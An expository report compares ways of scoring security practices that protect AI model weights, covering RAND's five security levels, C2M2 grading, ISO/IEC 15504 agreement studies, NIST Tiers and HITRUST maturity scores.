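# Graded Scores or Met-or-Unmet Judgments: Assessing the Security Practices That Protect AI Model Weights

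## Model weights, security levels and the scoring of a single practice

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To find out how well a company protects its weights, an assessor scores each item on a list of security practices. Practices that are only partly in place, such as a login rule that covers employees but not contractors, are difficult to score. Some assessors give them a grade such as "partially implemented", while others mark them unmet. Both methods come from ordinary computer security, and they can give readers quite different impressions of the same company.

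### Why the theft of weights is final

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work of developing a model in one digital object. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who takes the weights avoids paying for the training, data collection and research. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

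A company cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because the copy works without contact with the company's servers and the thief can duplicate it or post it online. The company's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the copy. According to RAND, which cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, the weights of a model near the front of the field at the time have already leaked once and perhaps twice. If an assessor scores a developer too generously, correcting the score later will not undo the leak of any model in the meantime.

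### What counts as a practice

A practice, which many security standards call a control, is one security measure that an assessor can examine and score. RAND lists well over a hundred, and three of them show how much they vary.

The most familiar practice is multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. In its basic form, the second factor is usually a text message or a phone app. A stricter version requires a physical security key, which staff must use again for every sensitive action or after a short interval such as 60 seconds.

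Another practice concerns stray copies. Researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work with them, and then nobody keeps track of the copy. RAND's storage rules apply to every copy, and RAND asks the developer either to block copies that break the rules or to search the network for them regularly.

The third limits what even trusted staff can do. Under one version, researchers may run any code on the machine that holds the weights, but the machine sends out very little data, for example less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Smuggling the model out through that channel would take decades, although RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might still be useful and advises a wide safety margin.

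Some practices include a number that an assessor can check. At RAND's second security level, for instance, staff have seven days to install security updates on personal devices. Other practices have no number, such as the requirement that management promote "a security mindset", and it is unclear how an assessor should score partial compliance with that requirement.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

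RAND sorts its practices into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It defines each level by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level can likely stop, and describes each class by its people, time and money. The table lists those descriptions and a few of the measures RAND adds at each level.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of one operation | Some measures added at this level |
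|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Physical security keys; weights on servers only; tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Restricted interfaces to the weights; insider-threat programme |
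| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on data leaving the system; specialised hardware for outside connections |
| SL5 | The top such institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | Weights on a completely isolated network, or inside purpose-built secure hardware |

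The wording is weaker for the highest level, SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. In 2024, RAND thought that no one could yet build such a system. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an Institute for Security and Technology page about an industry effort to change that, also puts current best practice at frontier AI organisations below SL5.

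Each level is defined by an outcome (the attacker fails) and has a benchmark, a list of the measures that RAND estimates are the minimum needed for that outcome. The levels are cumulative, so the SL3 list begins with everything in SL1 and SL2.

To draw up the lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help someone steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80 percent). An operation counted as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if it didn't complete the theft. RAND first placed each measure at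 the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it guards against, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Eight methods scored 1 for all three weaker classes but higher for state attackers, which is one reason SL4 and SL5 include measures that an ordinary company wouldn't consider.

The 38 attack methods matter for scoring because many of them work independently of one another. A developer that does everything else well can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. RAND's experts estimated that, at an average technology company with basic defences, even an amateur operation would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of exploiting such copies, and the two classes of state attacker would have a chance above 80 percent. Similarly, extra spending on software security does not protect against a bribed employee. This is why the RAND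 report's summary says that avoiding significant gaps "requires comprehensive implementation of a broad set of security practices".

The same summary names eight urgent priorities, including gathering all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND wrote in 2024 that most were feasible within about a year, but that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively implemented them. An assessor who visited one of these companies would have found many partly implemented practices.

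### What RAND says about part of a level

RAND gives no rule for judging a developer that has 40 of a level's 50 measures, or has all 50 but some only in part. It calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. A developer may also reach the same goal by other means, so a missing measure is not necessarily a gap.

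Several passages come close to a scoring rule, but they imply different standards. Each list from SL2 upwards first requires the organisation to have implemented "all" the controls of the levels below, which suggests a met-or-unmet test. The conclusion is looser and says organisations can use the benchmarks to assess whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level. Elsewhere the test is whether a developer's security "consistently falls short" of what experts expect. An assessor could not tell from any of these passages how to score a practice that covers 80 percent of the servers.

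RAND is more definite about two measures. A developer must maintain two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if one fails, they must treat the system's security as having failed, with no credit for any layer that held.

The other measure is "zero trust", an approach in which users and devices are not trusted merely because they are inside the network. RAND borrows a graded scale from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and sets a minimum grade for each security level: "Traditional" for SL1, "Initial" for SL2, "Advanced" for SL3 and "Optimal" for SL4. A developer at "Initial" has made some progress but does not meet the minimum for SL3. RAND does not use this method for its other measures and does not explain why.

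It would be hard to fill the gap by simply counting measures. RAND's experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones contributed most to security, and they disagreed more at higher levels. Without some agreement on which measures contribute most, it is unclear what "80 percent of SL3" means for stopping attackers.

Later work has not settled whether a practice should be graded or judged met or unmet. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the five security levels from weights to the research know-how behind them. They describe a level as a set of measures that together are sufficient against a given attacker, stress that no single measure gives complete protection, and again decline to offer a compliance regime. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,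 a preliminary draft that turns the top level into specific controls and says facilities on the protected network "must comply with all SL5 requirements". The draft still leaves some room for judgement, because the physical-security rules that apply depend on whether the developer mainly fears theft or also sabotage.

### Three things that a score can express

RAND recommends that a developer implement "mature and effective versions" of one level's controls before spending heavily on the next. That phrase contains three separate ideas, and much confusion about scoring comes from treating them as one.

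Implementation is how much of a practice is in place, including how many servers and people it covers and how many of its required parts exist. Management is how well the organisation runs the practice, for example whether someone has documented it, owns it, measures it and improves it. Security specialists often call this maturity. The Tiers in the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describe something similar for a whole organisation. Effectiveness is whether the practice stops an attacker.

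Suppose two developers search their networks for stray copies of weights. The first has a written procedure, a responsible manager and a monthly report to the board, but its search tool reaches only nine of its ten storage systems. The second uses a script that covers all ten of its systems every night, but only the engineer who wrote it knows how it works. The first developer scores higher on management and the second on implementation. The second developer's search is also more effective until the engineer leaves or the script breaks, because an intruder could take a forgotten copy from the system that the first developer's tool doesn't reach.

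A security practice can be fully implemented and well managed but still be ineffective. A company may require every employee to log in with a text-message code and may review the policy each quarter. An attacker who persuades one employee to read out a code will still get in, because text-message codes don't protect against that kind of attack.

Guidance on security measurement has long recognised part of this distinction. Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* separates metrics for how controls are implemented from metrics for their results, and adds a third type for how security events affect the organisation's business or mission. RAND's *Cybersecurity of Air Force Weapon Systems* warns that organisations drift towards what is easy to observe, usually compliance with policy, which "does not, in itself, reflect the actual state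 of cybersecurity".

In practice, a single mark often combines how fully a practice is implemented with how well it works. In MTSI's *AAIRAF Assessor Checklist v5.3* (2025), a contractor's checklist for AI security, "Yes" means that a practice is both fully implemented and effective, and "Partial" means that it is partially implemented or has deficiencies. Someone who reads "Partial" cannot tell whether half the servers lack the control or every server has a control that works badly, and these faults need different repairs. The assessor may explain in the notes which fault it is, but summaries of the results tend to leave the notes out. MTSI does rate the maturity of the organisation's security separately.

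### The question and three answers

An assessor has to decide what to record when a developer has implemented a practice only in part. This question arises whenever a company claims to have reached one of RAND's security levels or an outsider checks that claim.

One way to score a practice is to grade it. The US Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) uses four grades of implementation. Supporters of grading want the record to show how much of a practice a developer has implemented. A second way is to judge each practice met or unmet. Supporters of this approach argue that an incomplete control may protect nothing, so a developer should get no credit until it has fully implemented the practice. A third way is to grade the practice and set a minimum passing grade, much as RAND does with zero trust. This keeps the detail and also gives a pass-or-fail result, but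 someone has to choose the passing grade.

The choice among scoring methods depends partly on how much protection a half-implemented practice gives, and partly on how developers and readers respond to the score.

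## The case for grading each practice: the C2M2 scale

C2M2 is a self-evaluation method, so organisations grade themselves. The US Department of Energy released it in 2012 for electricity companies and later removed the references to that industry, according to an intermediate edition, *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* (2019). Version 2.1 lists 356 practices in ten domains, such as access management, incident response and third-party risk.

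### From the workshop to the report

The organisation first chooses what to evaluate. In its self-evaluation guide, the Department of Energy advises picking a part of the business, such as power generation or a pipeline network, whose staff all manage security in a similar way. If two groups with different habits share one evaluation, they have to compromise on answers that may describe neither group accurately. A senior manager sponsors the exercise. The people who plan, run and maintain the systems then attend a workshop, which is held in one day or split into several shorter online sessions.

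During the workshop, a facilitator goes through the practices one at a time and explains the purpose of each. The participants choose one of four grades for each practice. The facilitator stays neutral and helps them reach a consensus, which here means that all participants feel heard and can support the answer, even if some disagree with it. A scribe enters the grade and the reasons for it in a software tool, which generates a report after the last answer is entered. The report contains every grade, the notes, and a list of the practices that are partially implemented or not implemented.

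The Department of Energy recommends setting aside at least eight hours for the evaluation, and eight hours allows about 80 seconds per practice before any breaks. Participants therefore answer mostly from what they already know about their systems and have little time to check it. The Department notes that an organisation could adapt the model for a more rigorous evaluation. It does not intend the model for regulatory use, and its tools keep the results on the organisation's own computers. Participants who grade their own controls in private have less reason to inflate their grades than a company that plans to publish its results.

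### Grades for practices and levels for domains

The table gives the Department's description of each grade. The last column comes from a worked example in the guide. That example concerns the PROGRAM domain, which covers running the cybersecurity programme as a whole.

| Grade | Description | Counts as performed? | Practices in the PROGRAM example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Complete | Yes | 3 |
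| Largely implemented | Complete, but with a recognised opportunity for improvement | Yes | 12 |
| Partially implemented | Incomplete, with multiple opportunities for improvement | No | 7 |
| Not implemented | Absent | No | 2 |

These grades are easy to confuse with C2M2's maturity indicator levels (MILs), because there are also four of those, from MIL0 to MIL3. A grade describes one practice, while a MIL describes a whole domain, so a company's multifactor authentication can't be "at MIL2".

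The Department assigns every practice to MIL1, MIL2 or MIL3. To reach a level in a domain, an organisation must perform every practice at that level and at the levels below it. Version 2.1 makes clear that a practice counts as performed if it is graded "largely" or "fully" implemented, so a single "partially" is enough to miss the level. The 2019 edition's explanation of the levels mentions only that an organisation must perform all the practices, which readers could mistake for a demand for full implementation.

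The PROGRAM domain has 24 practices: two at MIL1, 13 at MIL2 and nine at MIL3. In the example, 15 of them count as performed and nine do not, so the domain misses MIL3. It has reached at least MIL1, because the Department of Energy names the only two domains that fell short of that level, and PROGRAM is not one of them. It has reached MIL2 only if all nine shortfalls are MIL3 practices; otherwise it stays at MIL1. If only full implementation counted, the organisation would get credit for three practices in this domain instead of 15.

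The two domains that missed MIL1, RESPONSE and WORKFORCE, are at MIL0 because some of their MIL1 practices were only partially implemented. The Department summarises MIL0 as "Practices are not performed", which would mislead anyone who saw the level without the grades, because staff in those domains were performing at least part of the work.

A MIL also depends on management practices, such as written procedures and adequate staffing. It therefore reflects both how much of the work an organisation does and how well it manages that work, whereas the grade for a single technical practice reflects only how fully the organisation has implemented it.

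### Telling "largely" from "partially"

Since the pass mark lies between "largely" and "partially", the difference between those two grades matters most. The Department tells facilitators to agree with the group on that difference early in the workshop. It suggests asking how many actions remain before the practice is fully implemented. If one action remains, or if the group considers the remaining actions minor, the practice is largely implemented. If more than one remains, the practice may be partially or largely implemented depending on the number, but the Department does not say at what number the grade changes.

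Counting actions is quick, but the result depends on how people divide up the work. One team might list "Extend the login rule to contractors" as a single action, although it may take months and leave model weights exposed in the meantime. Another team might split the same job into five actions and give itself a lower grade.

Many practices have more than one part. The Department gives the example of a practice that requires a security architecture strategy to be "established and maintained" in line with the organisation's other plans. If the strategy exists but nobody updates it routinely, the group should consider rating the practice "largely implemented". That is hard to reconcile with the definition of "largely" as complete, because maintenance, which the practice requires, is missing. The organisation still gets full credit for the practice when it calculates its level.

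The Department is stricter about practices that build on other practices. One, for example, calls for threat monitoring that can trigger predefined states of operation. An organisation that has not defined those states should not grade the practice as largely or fully implemented, however good its monitoring is. The guide identifies 15 practices that depend on others in this way, and six of them depend on the same document, the organisation's profile of the threats it faces. Many other practices have looser links, which the Department considers less likely to affect the grades.

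Participants grade what exists on the day of the workshop, so planned work doesn't count. The scribe records unfinished projects in the notes so that the organisation can update its grade later. Participants should also disregard a disaster recovery plan that is so out of date that nobody could use it.

C2M2 also records partial coverage by splitting an activity into several practices at rising levels. For example, at MIL1 an inventory of equipment and software needs to list only the assets important to the organisation's work. At MIL2 it must include assets that an attacker could exploit, and at MIL3 it must include everything. A company that lists only its important assets can grade the MIL1 practice as fully implemented while the MIL3 practice remains incomplete. An assessor could judge each of these narrower practices met or unmet, so someone who prefers that approach could use this part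 of C2M2 without the grades.

### Older versions of the scale

The four grades are older than C2M2. In the 1990s an international project called SPICE drafted a standard for assessing how organisations develop software, which became ISO/IEC 15504. Assessors rated each item as not, partially, largely or fully achieved. In an early draft, the items were individual practices and the scale used "adequate" instead of "achieved". Later drafts applied the ratings to "process attributes", which are broader properties, such as how well an organisation manages a process's performance. A successor standard, ISO/IEC 33020, also applies them to attributes (ISO/IEC, 2019).

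The ISO/IEC standards attach percentages to the four bands:

- Not achieved: 0 to 15 percent
- Partially achieved: more than 15 and up to 50 percent
- Largely achieved: more than 50 and up to 85 percent
- Fully achieved: more than 85 percent

These percentages express how far an organisation has achieved an attribute, not the share of its servers or staff that a control covers. C2M2's definitions contain no percentages. "Fully" begins just above 85 percent on the ISO/IEC scale but means complete in C2M2, so grades on the two scales aren't interchangeable.

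The rule for reaching a level also differs. C2M2 accepts "largely" at every level. The draft ISO/IEC standard described in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) accepted "largely achieved" only for the attributes of the level that an organisation was trying to reach, and required "fully achieved" for those of every lower level. Under a rule like the ISO/IEC one, the PROGRAM domain would need full implementation of all 15 practices at MIL1 and MIL2 before it could reach MIL3, and it has only three fully implemented practices in total.

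CMMI, a model for improving how organisations develop products and services, is a closer relative of C2M2. CMMI appraisers grade individual practices, as C2M2 participants do. Under SCAMPI, the appraisal method for earlier versions of CMMI, a practice with adequate evidence was graded "fully implemented" if the appraisal team noted no weaknesses and "largely implemented" if it noted any. If evidence was missing or inadequate, the grade was "partially implemented" or "not implemented". A fifth label, "not yet", applied to projects that had not reached the stage where they would need the practice. To satisfy a goal, an organisation generally needed a grade of at least "largely implemented" on every practice under it. It also could not have remaining weaknesses that together seriously undermined the goal. More recent versions of CMMI use similar grades, with "meets" in place of "implemented".

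SCAMPI came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose staff also worked on C2M2. That may explain why the two definitions of "largely" are so similar. The methods differ more in who assigns the grades. A CMMI appraisal team must find evidence for each grade, while a C2M2 group can agree on one through discussion alone.

### What an organisation gains from grades

The main argument for grading is that it preserves information the organisation has already collected. A strict met-or-unmet record of the PROGRAM domain would show three practices met and 21 unmet. The graded record separates those 21 into 12 that are nearly finished, seven that need more work and two that are absent. A security manager could plan next year's work from the graded record, but with only the strict one would have to repeat much of the assessment.

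Grades also let an organisation set a different target for each practice. The Department of Energy suggests that "largely" may sometimes provide enough capability at a lower cost than "fully". It also accepts that an organisation may reasonably leave a practice partially implemented, or skip it, if the practice has no value for its security programme. This flexibility suits a company managing its own risks. It is less suitable when other people would bear much of the harm, because the company could meet all its own targets and still have gaps that those people would not accept.

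However, an organisation cannot decide what to fix first from grades alone. Finishing a "largely implemented" practice may be cheap and bring little benefit, while starting an absent one may be urgent. The Department advises organisations to also consider cost, available staff and the importance of the gap, which the grade does not include.

Supporters of grading can also argue that it shows partial progress. Suppose a company spends a year extending a control across its systems. Its grade might rise from "not" to "partially" after four months and to "largely" after nine, whereas a strict met-or-unmet record would show no change until the work was finished. The Department recommends repeating the evaluation periodically, and its tools can compare results from different dates. Visible progress may help a security team defend its budget, although the MIL does not rise until every practice at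 the next level has reached at least "largely".

Another argument for grades is that they reduce the temptation to round up. When a control is nearly finished, an assessor with only two options must give it either no credit or too much, while "largely implemented" lets the assessor answer honestly. This claim about assessors' motives is plausible, but the trials described below did not test it. The argument is also weaker when a pass mark is applied to the grades. In C2M2, the temptation moves to the line between "partially" and "largely", where one generous answer can raise the level of a whole domain.

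### Whether assessors agree on the middle grades

These benefits depend on different assessors giving the same practice the same grade. If they cannot reliably distinguish "partially" from "largely", the extra grades may add more noise than information. Researchers examined this during the trials of the ISO/IEC 15504 drafts. The trials covered software development, not security, but the drafts' four bands were nearly the same as C2M2's.

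The researchers asked two assessors to hear the same interviews and rate the same items independently. They then measured agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers set 0.4 as the minimum acceptable value. To test whether four grades were too many, they merged some of the grades in the completed ratings. A three-grade version combined "largely" with "partially". A two-grade version combined "fully" with "largely", and "partially" with "not". Merging grades can never lower the raw percentage of agreement, because two assessors who chose the same grade still agree after the merge. A fair comparison therefore needs the correction for chance.

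El Emam, Briand and Smith, in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (1996), studied 15 software processes at a British aircraft manufacturer. A company employee and an outside assessor rated the practices within each process and agreed perfectly on four processes. Merging grades in at least one of the two ways improved agreement for eight of the other 11. The two-grade version raised kappa for seven processes and lowered it for four.

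Simon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the four-grade scale in their study of the French pharmaceutical company Sanofi. Two outside assessors rated 40 instances of software processes on five attributes. The four-grade scale produced the highest kappa, or tied for it, on four of the five attributes. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Study | What the assessors rated | Four grades | Three grades | Two grades |
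|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Emam and colleagues | Implementing software design | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| El Emam and colleagues | Planning a project | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| El Emam and colleagues | Quality assurance | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Simon and colleagues | Performance of the process | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Simon and colleagues | Management of performance | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Simon and colleagues | Management of work products | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |

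Simon and colleagues attribute the zero in the last row to a lack of variation in the merged ratings. For example, if two assessors each pass 39 of 40 items but fail different ones, they agree on 38 items, or 95 percent. But with so many passes, they would agree about 95 percent of the time by chance, so their kappa is roughly zero.

Part of the difference between the studies may come from the statistics they used. El Emam and colleagues treated all disagreements as equally serious. Simon and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between neighbouring grades less than one between distant grades. Weighting makes no difference when there are only two grades, but it tends to favour a four-grade scale, because most disagreements on that scale are likely to be between neighbouring grades.

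The British study resembles C2M2 more closely, since its assessors graded individual practices and one assessor in each pair worked for the company. It gives some support to the worry about too many grades. However, both studies were small, and they compared ratings that assessors made alone, before any discussion, while a group decides each C2M2 grade. El Emam and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that ratings agreed after discussion would be more reliable, but they did not measure this.

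Neither study tested a strict met-or-unmet judgment in which only full implementation passes. The researchers merged "fully" with "largely", so their dividing line matched C2M2's own pass mark. They also created the two-grade scale after the assessors finished, and assessors who must choose between "met" and "unmet" from the start might behave differently.

A later survey, *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* (El-Emam and Jung, 2000), collected questionnaires from the lead assessors of 57 assessments around the world. In 98 percent of cases, the lead assessor said the team understood the four ratings at least moderately well. But the boundary between "largely" and "partially" caused the most trouble. Lead assessors usually found it difficult to understand in 44 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the boundary between "fully" and "largely" and 21 percent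 for the one between "partially" and "not".

C2M2's pass mark is therefore at the boundary that assessors found hardest to judge. Replacing the four grades with a pass or fail at the same point would hide the difficulty without removing it. A strict test that accepted only full implementation would set the pass mark at a boundary that fewer assessors found difficult, which is a point in favour of strict met-or-unmet judgments. However, the survey measured how difficult assessors found each distinction, not how often they made mistakes.

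El-Emam and Jung advised users of the ISO/IEC model to test how much confusion between "largely" and "partially" could change the final result. The same test would be useful in C2M2. The PROGRAM domain has only two practices at MIL1, so if another group of participants graded either of them "partially", the domain would fall to MIL0, even if their other 23 grades were the same.

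## Grading how well a practice is managed: NIST Tiers and HITRUST scores

C2M2 deals with management mainly through separate practices, such as keeping written procedures. Two other American schemes give management a larger role. The four Tiers in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework describe how rigorously a whole organisation handles cyber risk. HITRUST, which writes data protection standards and certifies organisations against them, grades the management of each requirement separately. Some consultants and software vendors use NIST's Tiers to grade single controls, which can produce misleading scores.

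### The four Tiers

NIST's framework lists the outcomes that good security should achieve and leaves the methods to the organisation. It sorts these outcomes into six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each Function contains Categories, such as data security, and each Category contains Subcategories, which are single outcomes such as "Incidents are contained".

Version 2.0 of the framework (NIST, 2024) describes each Tier in two ways. One description covers governance and applies to the Govern Function, and the other covers risk management and applies to the other five Functions. The table summarizes both.

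| Tier | Governance | Management |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Partial | Leaders apply the risk strategy ad hoc and set priorities without a formal basis | Staff handle risks case by case and know little about risks from suppliers |
| 2: Risk Informed | Managers approve security practices but may not make them policy everywhere | The organisation knows its risks but has no organisation-wide approach and shares information informally |
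| 3: Repeatable | Formal policies exist, and the organisation reviews and updates them | Staff follow consistent methods across the organisation and monitor risks continuously |
| 4: Adaptive | Executives weigh cyber risk alongside financial risk and budget for it | The organisation adapts its practices using past incidents and predictive indicators |

None of these descriptions is about a particular control. An AI developer could have the formal policies, regular reviews and trained staff that Tier 3 requires and still have a forgotten copy of its weights on a badly protected server. Good management makes this less likely, but a Tier 3 rating alone doesn't rule it out.

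### How an organisation chooses a Tier

Senior leaders generally choose the Tier, according to NIST's quick-start guide, Special Publication 1302 (NIST, 2024). They consider the organisation's current practices, the threats it faces, its legal duties, its suppliers and its resources. The Tier should be feasible and reduce the risk to critical assets to a level the organisation accepts. They can choose one Tier for the whole organisation or different Tiers for different Functions or Categories. NIST advises against choosing Tiers for individual Subcategories, because Tiers for Functions or Categories give a better sense of how the organisation manages risk.

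A chosen Tier is therefore partly a target. In NIST's example, leaders decide that the organisation should be at Tier 2 for the Identify and Protect Functions. Staff then record how well each Category in those Functions currently matches the Tier 2 description. This record goes in a separate document, the Current Profile, which also covers how far the organisation achieves each security outcome. A developer that announces it has "selected Tier 3" may be describing an aim, and an outsider would need the Current Profile to learn how close the developer is to meeting it.

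### What NIST has said about maturity levels

NIST has changed its wording on whether the Tiers measure maturity. After the first edition of 2014, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components* stated that the Tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels". They were meant to help an organisation judge whether it had integrated cyber risk well enough into its wider risk management, given its mission and appetite for risk. The 2018 edition, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, stated that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels."

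The 2024 edition has no such sentence, and the components section of NIST's current *Frequently Asked Questions* web page no longer includes the question. NIST's advice on moving up has changed little, however, so these omissions should not be read as an endorsement of the Tiers as maturity levels. NIST encourages a higher Tier when risks or legal mandates are greater, or when the benefits justify the cost. An organisation can therefore be right to stay at Tier 2, whereas readers of a maturity scale usually assume that the highest level is best.

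### When consultants give a Tier to each control

ISMS Copilot, a compliance software vendor, offers a template that assigns a Tier to every relevant Category and Subcategory. The template adds a level 0, "Not Implemented", below NIST's four Tiers, and ends with a summary of "overall maturity" for each Function. CyberSaint's *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework Implementation Tiers Explained* warns against treating the Tiers as a maturity model, and then advertises a product that uses them for scoring.

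The first problem is that the added zero concerns whether a control exists, while the other four levels concern how an organisation manages risk. Suppose one developer encrypts half of its copies of the weights under a formal policy that it reviews every quarter, and another encrypts every copy out of habit, with no policy. An assessor using the template could reasonably give the first developer a 3 and the second a 1. Because Tier 1 is called "Partial", a reader would probably conclude that the second developer had encrypted only some of its copies.

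The descriptions also don't fit individual controls. Tier 4 includes a budget based on the organisation's present and predicted risks, but an encryption setting has no such budget. Assessors have to invent a meaning for "Adaptive encryption", and their meanings may differ.

NIST allows organisations to rewrite the Tier descriptions, so a company could write sensible definitions for individual controls, and these might work well internally. But the company's "Tier 3" would mean something different from another company's, and NIST doesn't certify anyone's use of the framework.

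### HITRUST's five levels

HITRUST designed its scale for single requirements. Its standard is also called the CSF, although it is a different document from NIST's framework. In *Evaluating Control Maturity Using the HITRUST Approach*, HITRUST (2020) criticises assessors who check only whether a control is in place. It considers grades for partial implementation more useful but still inadequate, because they don't show whether the control will keep working. HITRUST therefore rates each requirement on five levels, which it adapted from an older NIST review method called PRISMA. The weights add up to 100 points:

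- Policy (15 points): management has formally required the control.
- Procedure (20 points): instructions explain how to carry it out.
- Implemented (40 points): the control operates on the systems and sites that the assessment covers.
- Measured (10 points): the organisation regularly checks that the control works.
- Managed (15 points): the organisation investigates and corrects the problems those checks reveal.

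HITRUST changed its weights at the end of 2019, according to BDO's *HITRUST CSF Assurance Program Updates* (2019). The compliance-software company Vanta lists the same five weights as HITRUST's 2020 guide.

Not every HITRUST certificate covers all five levels. The current edition of HITRUST's *Assessment Handbook* describes two lighter assessments that score only the Implemented level. The fullest assessment, the r2, adds Policy and Procedure, and the organisation decides whether to include Measured and Managed. A customer therefore can't assume from a certificate that anyone graded how the organisation measures its controls.

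HITRUST's evidence rules are much stricter than those for a C2M2 workshop. An outside assessor must test each requirement and can't rely on interviews alone. A new control must have operated for 90 days before the assessor tests it, and a new policy or procedure must have been in force for 60 days.

### Scoring one requirement

For each level, the HITRUST assessor first works out coverage, the share of a requirement's parts that the organisation has addressed. The assessor also judges strength, which is measured differently at each level. For Policy, strength depends on whether the policy is written, unwritten or absent. For Implemented, it is the share of systems or sites where the control operates.

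A grid in the scoring rubric from HITRUST (2023) turns coverage and strength into one of five ratings. When strength is at its highest, the rating follows coverage:

| Coverage | Rating | Share of the level's points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 percent | Non-compliant | 0 |
| 11 to 32 percent | Somewhat compliant | 25 percent |
| 33 to 65 percent | Partially compliant | 50 percent |
| 66 to 89 percent | Mostly compliant | 75 percent |
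| 90 to 100 percent | Fully compliant | 100 percent |

The requirement's score is the sum of the five levels' ratings, each multiplied by that level's weight. HITRUST's 2020 guide works through the example of a hospital that must encrypt its portable devices. The hospital has encrypted its smartphones and Windows laptops but has no procedure for a small number of Mac laptops because its researchers resisted.

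| Level | What the assessor found | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Executives signed a policy that covers all the devices | 100 percent | 15 × 1.00 = 15 |
| Procedure | Written procedures cover everything except the Macs | 75 percent | 20 × 0.75 = 15 |
| Implemented | The hospital encrypted everything except the Macs | 75 percent | 40 × 0.75 = 30 |
| Measured | Software can report which devices have encryption, but leaders lost interest | 25 percent | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
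| Managed | Nobody uses the reports to correct problems | 0 percent | 15 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | | | 62.5 |

HITRUST prints the total as 62.25, apparently by mistake. In a full assessment, it would average this score with the scores for the other requirements in the same domain and compare the average with a pass mark.

Windows machines account for 95 percent of the hospital's devices, so Macs make up no more than 5 percent. HITRUST's guide treats its percentage bands as illustrative and rates the implementation "mostly compliant". Because the control operates on more than 90 percent of the devices, an assessor who applied the 2023 rubric strictly would have to rate it "fully compliant", which would raise the total to 72.5. At an AI company, the exempt laptops might belong to the researchers who work with the weights, and the highest rating would then hide the most important gap.

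### Why management might deserve a grade

An implementation grade describes a control on the day of the assessment, but people rely on the result for much longer. HITRUST's r2 certificate lasts two years, with a check after one year. During that time engineers leave, companies add servers and busy teams skip routine work. A written procedure lets a qualified newcomer take over a control. Regular measurement can reveal that a tool has stopped working. This matters for a control such as the nightly search for stray copies of weights, because a broken search produces no alerts, just like a working search that finds no copies.

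Most of the evidence that mature controls last longer comes from organisations with a stake in the finding. Vumetric's *HITRUST is pioneering a new approach to infosec control maturity scoring* (2019) reproduces an announcement in which HITRUST said ten years of its assessment data had confirmed that maturity scores predict whether controls will remain effective. Assessment data are better evidence that highly scored controls keep their scores than that they stop attackers.

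HITRUST also cites research by Forrester Consulting, which found that the most mature organisations had roughly half as many breaches as the least mature. That research covered only identity and access management. It also compared whole organisations, and the more mature ones may have had more money and better staff. The argument that management helps controls last is persuasive in itself, but these figures don't show how much a maturity grade should count.

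### The paperwork objection

The main objection is that good documents can raise the score of a weak control. The advisory firm Wolf & Company tells its clients that policies and procedures make up 35 percent of a HITRUST control score. If an organisation leaves out the Measured and Managed levels, they account for 35 of the remaining 75 points.

HITRUST can give a company with a half-implemented control a higher score than one that implements it fully. In one example from its handbook, a company gets full marks for its policy and procedure on keeping audit logs, but only 50 percent for implementation. Those ratings yield 15 + 20 + 20 = 55 points. Another company might keep all its logs correctly but have only unwritten rules, which earn at most a quarter of the points for Policy and Procedure. Without any measurement, it would get 3.75 + 5 + 40 = 48.75 points. Concerns about documentation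 extend beyond HITRUST's critics, and the Pentagon removed maturity requirements from its scheme for certifying contractors.

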